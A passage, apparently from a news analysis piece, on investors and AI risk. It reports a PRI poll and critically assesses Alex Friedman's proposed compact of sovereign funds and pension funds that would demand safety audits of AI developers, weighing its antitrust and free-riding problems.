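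The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, takes the danger more seriously than it once did. In a poll at its anniversary event in London, 66% of respondents said that AI had at least as much potential for harm over the next five years as climate risk. Attendees are probably more worried than the average investor. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the PRI, noted that investors were largely absent from the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, and urged them to gather evidence on AI risk and help shape regulation. Most of the dangers they discuss, such as the concentration of computing power and disruption to jobs, fall well short of catastrophe.

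### An asset owners' compact

Alex Friedman proposed in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (2026) that sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments form a compact to treat existential risk as a binding consideration when they invest. Friedman co-founded Novata, which sells tools for collecting data on companies' social and environmental performance, so his company might benefit from the reporting he recommends.

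Members would agree on measures of their exposure to dangerous technologies and require every asset manager they employ to report those measures. An independent non-profit would combine the results so each member could compare itself with the others. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits before receiving the members' money. This would give developers a reason to accept outside testing, provided the auditors could measure the risk.

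Friedman calculates that the institutions he discusses manage more than $75 trillion, about 70% of world GDP, and describes them as owning most of the world economy. The comparison exaggerates their power, because GDP is one year's output and the world's wealth is several times larger. But AI developers would still notice if these investors moved even a tenth of that money together.

Friedman's precedents are mixed. The Sullivan Principles, which set standards for American companies in apartheid South Africa from 1977, won support from major investors. But Leon Sullivan, who wrote them, renounced them in 1987 and called for a boycott instead. Friedman's other model is the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers created in 1971 to pool information about losses. It could draw on records of many past accidents, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

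Friedman argues that the compact would carry no antitrust risk because it resembles this pool of insurance data. That may be true of the reporting, but refusing capital to companies that fail an agreed standard goes further, because investors would be acting together to restrict what a company can do. Given the Texas lawsuit, his confidence looks premature.

The compact would also face the free-riding problem that it tries to solve. A fund that turned down a profitable developer would bear the whole loss of return, while any reduction in risk would benefit every investor, including those that bought the shares instead. Refusing to buy existing shares also wouldn't directly take money from the developer, because buyers pay the previous owner. Refusing to invest is a stronger threat when a developer needs new capital, so investors could ask OpenAI, which is still raising money, for independent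 audits before they buy new shares.
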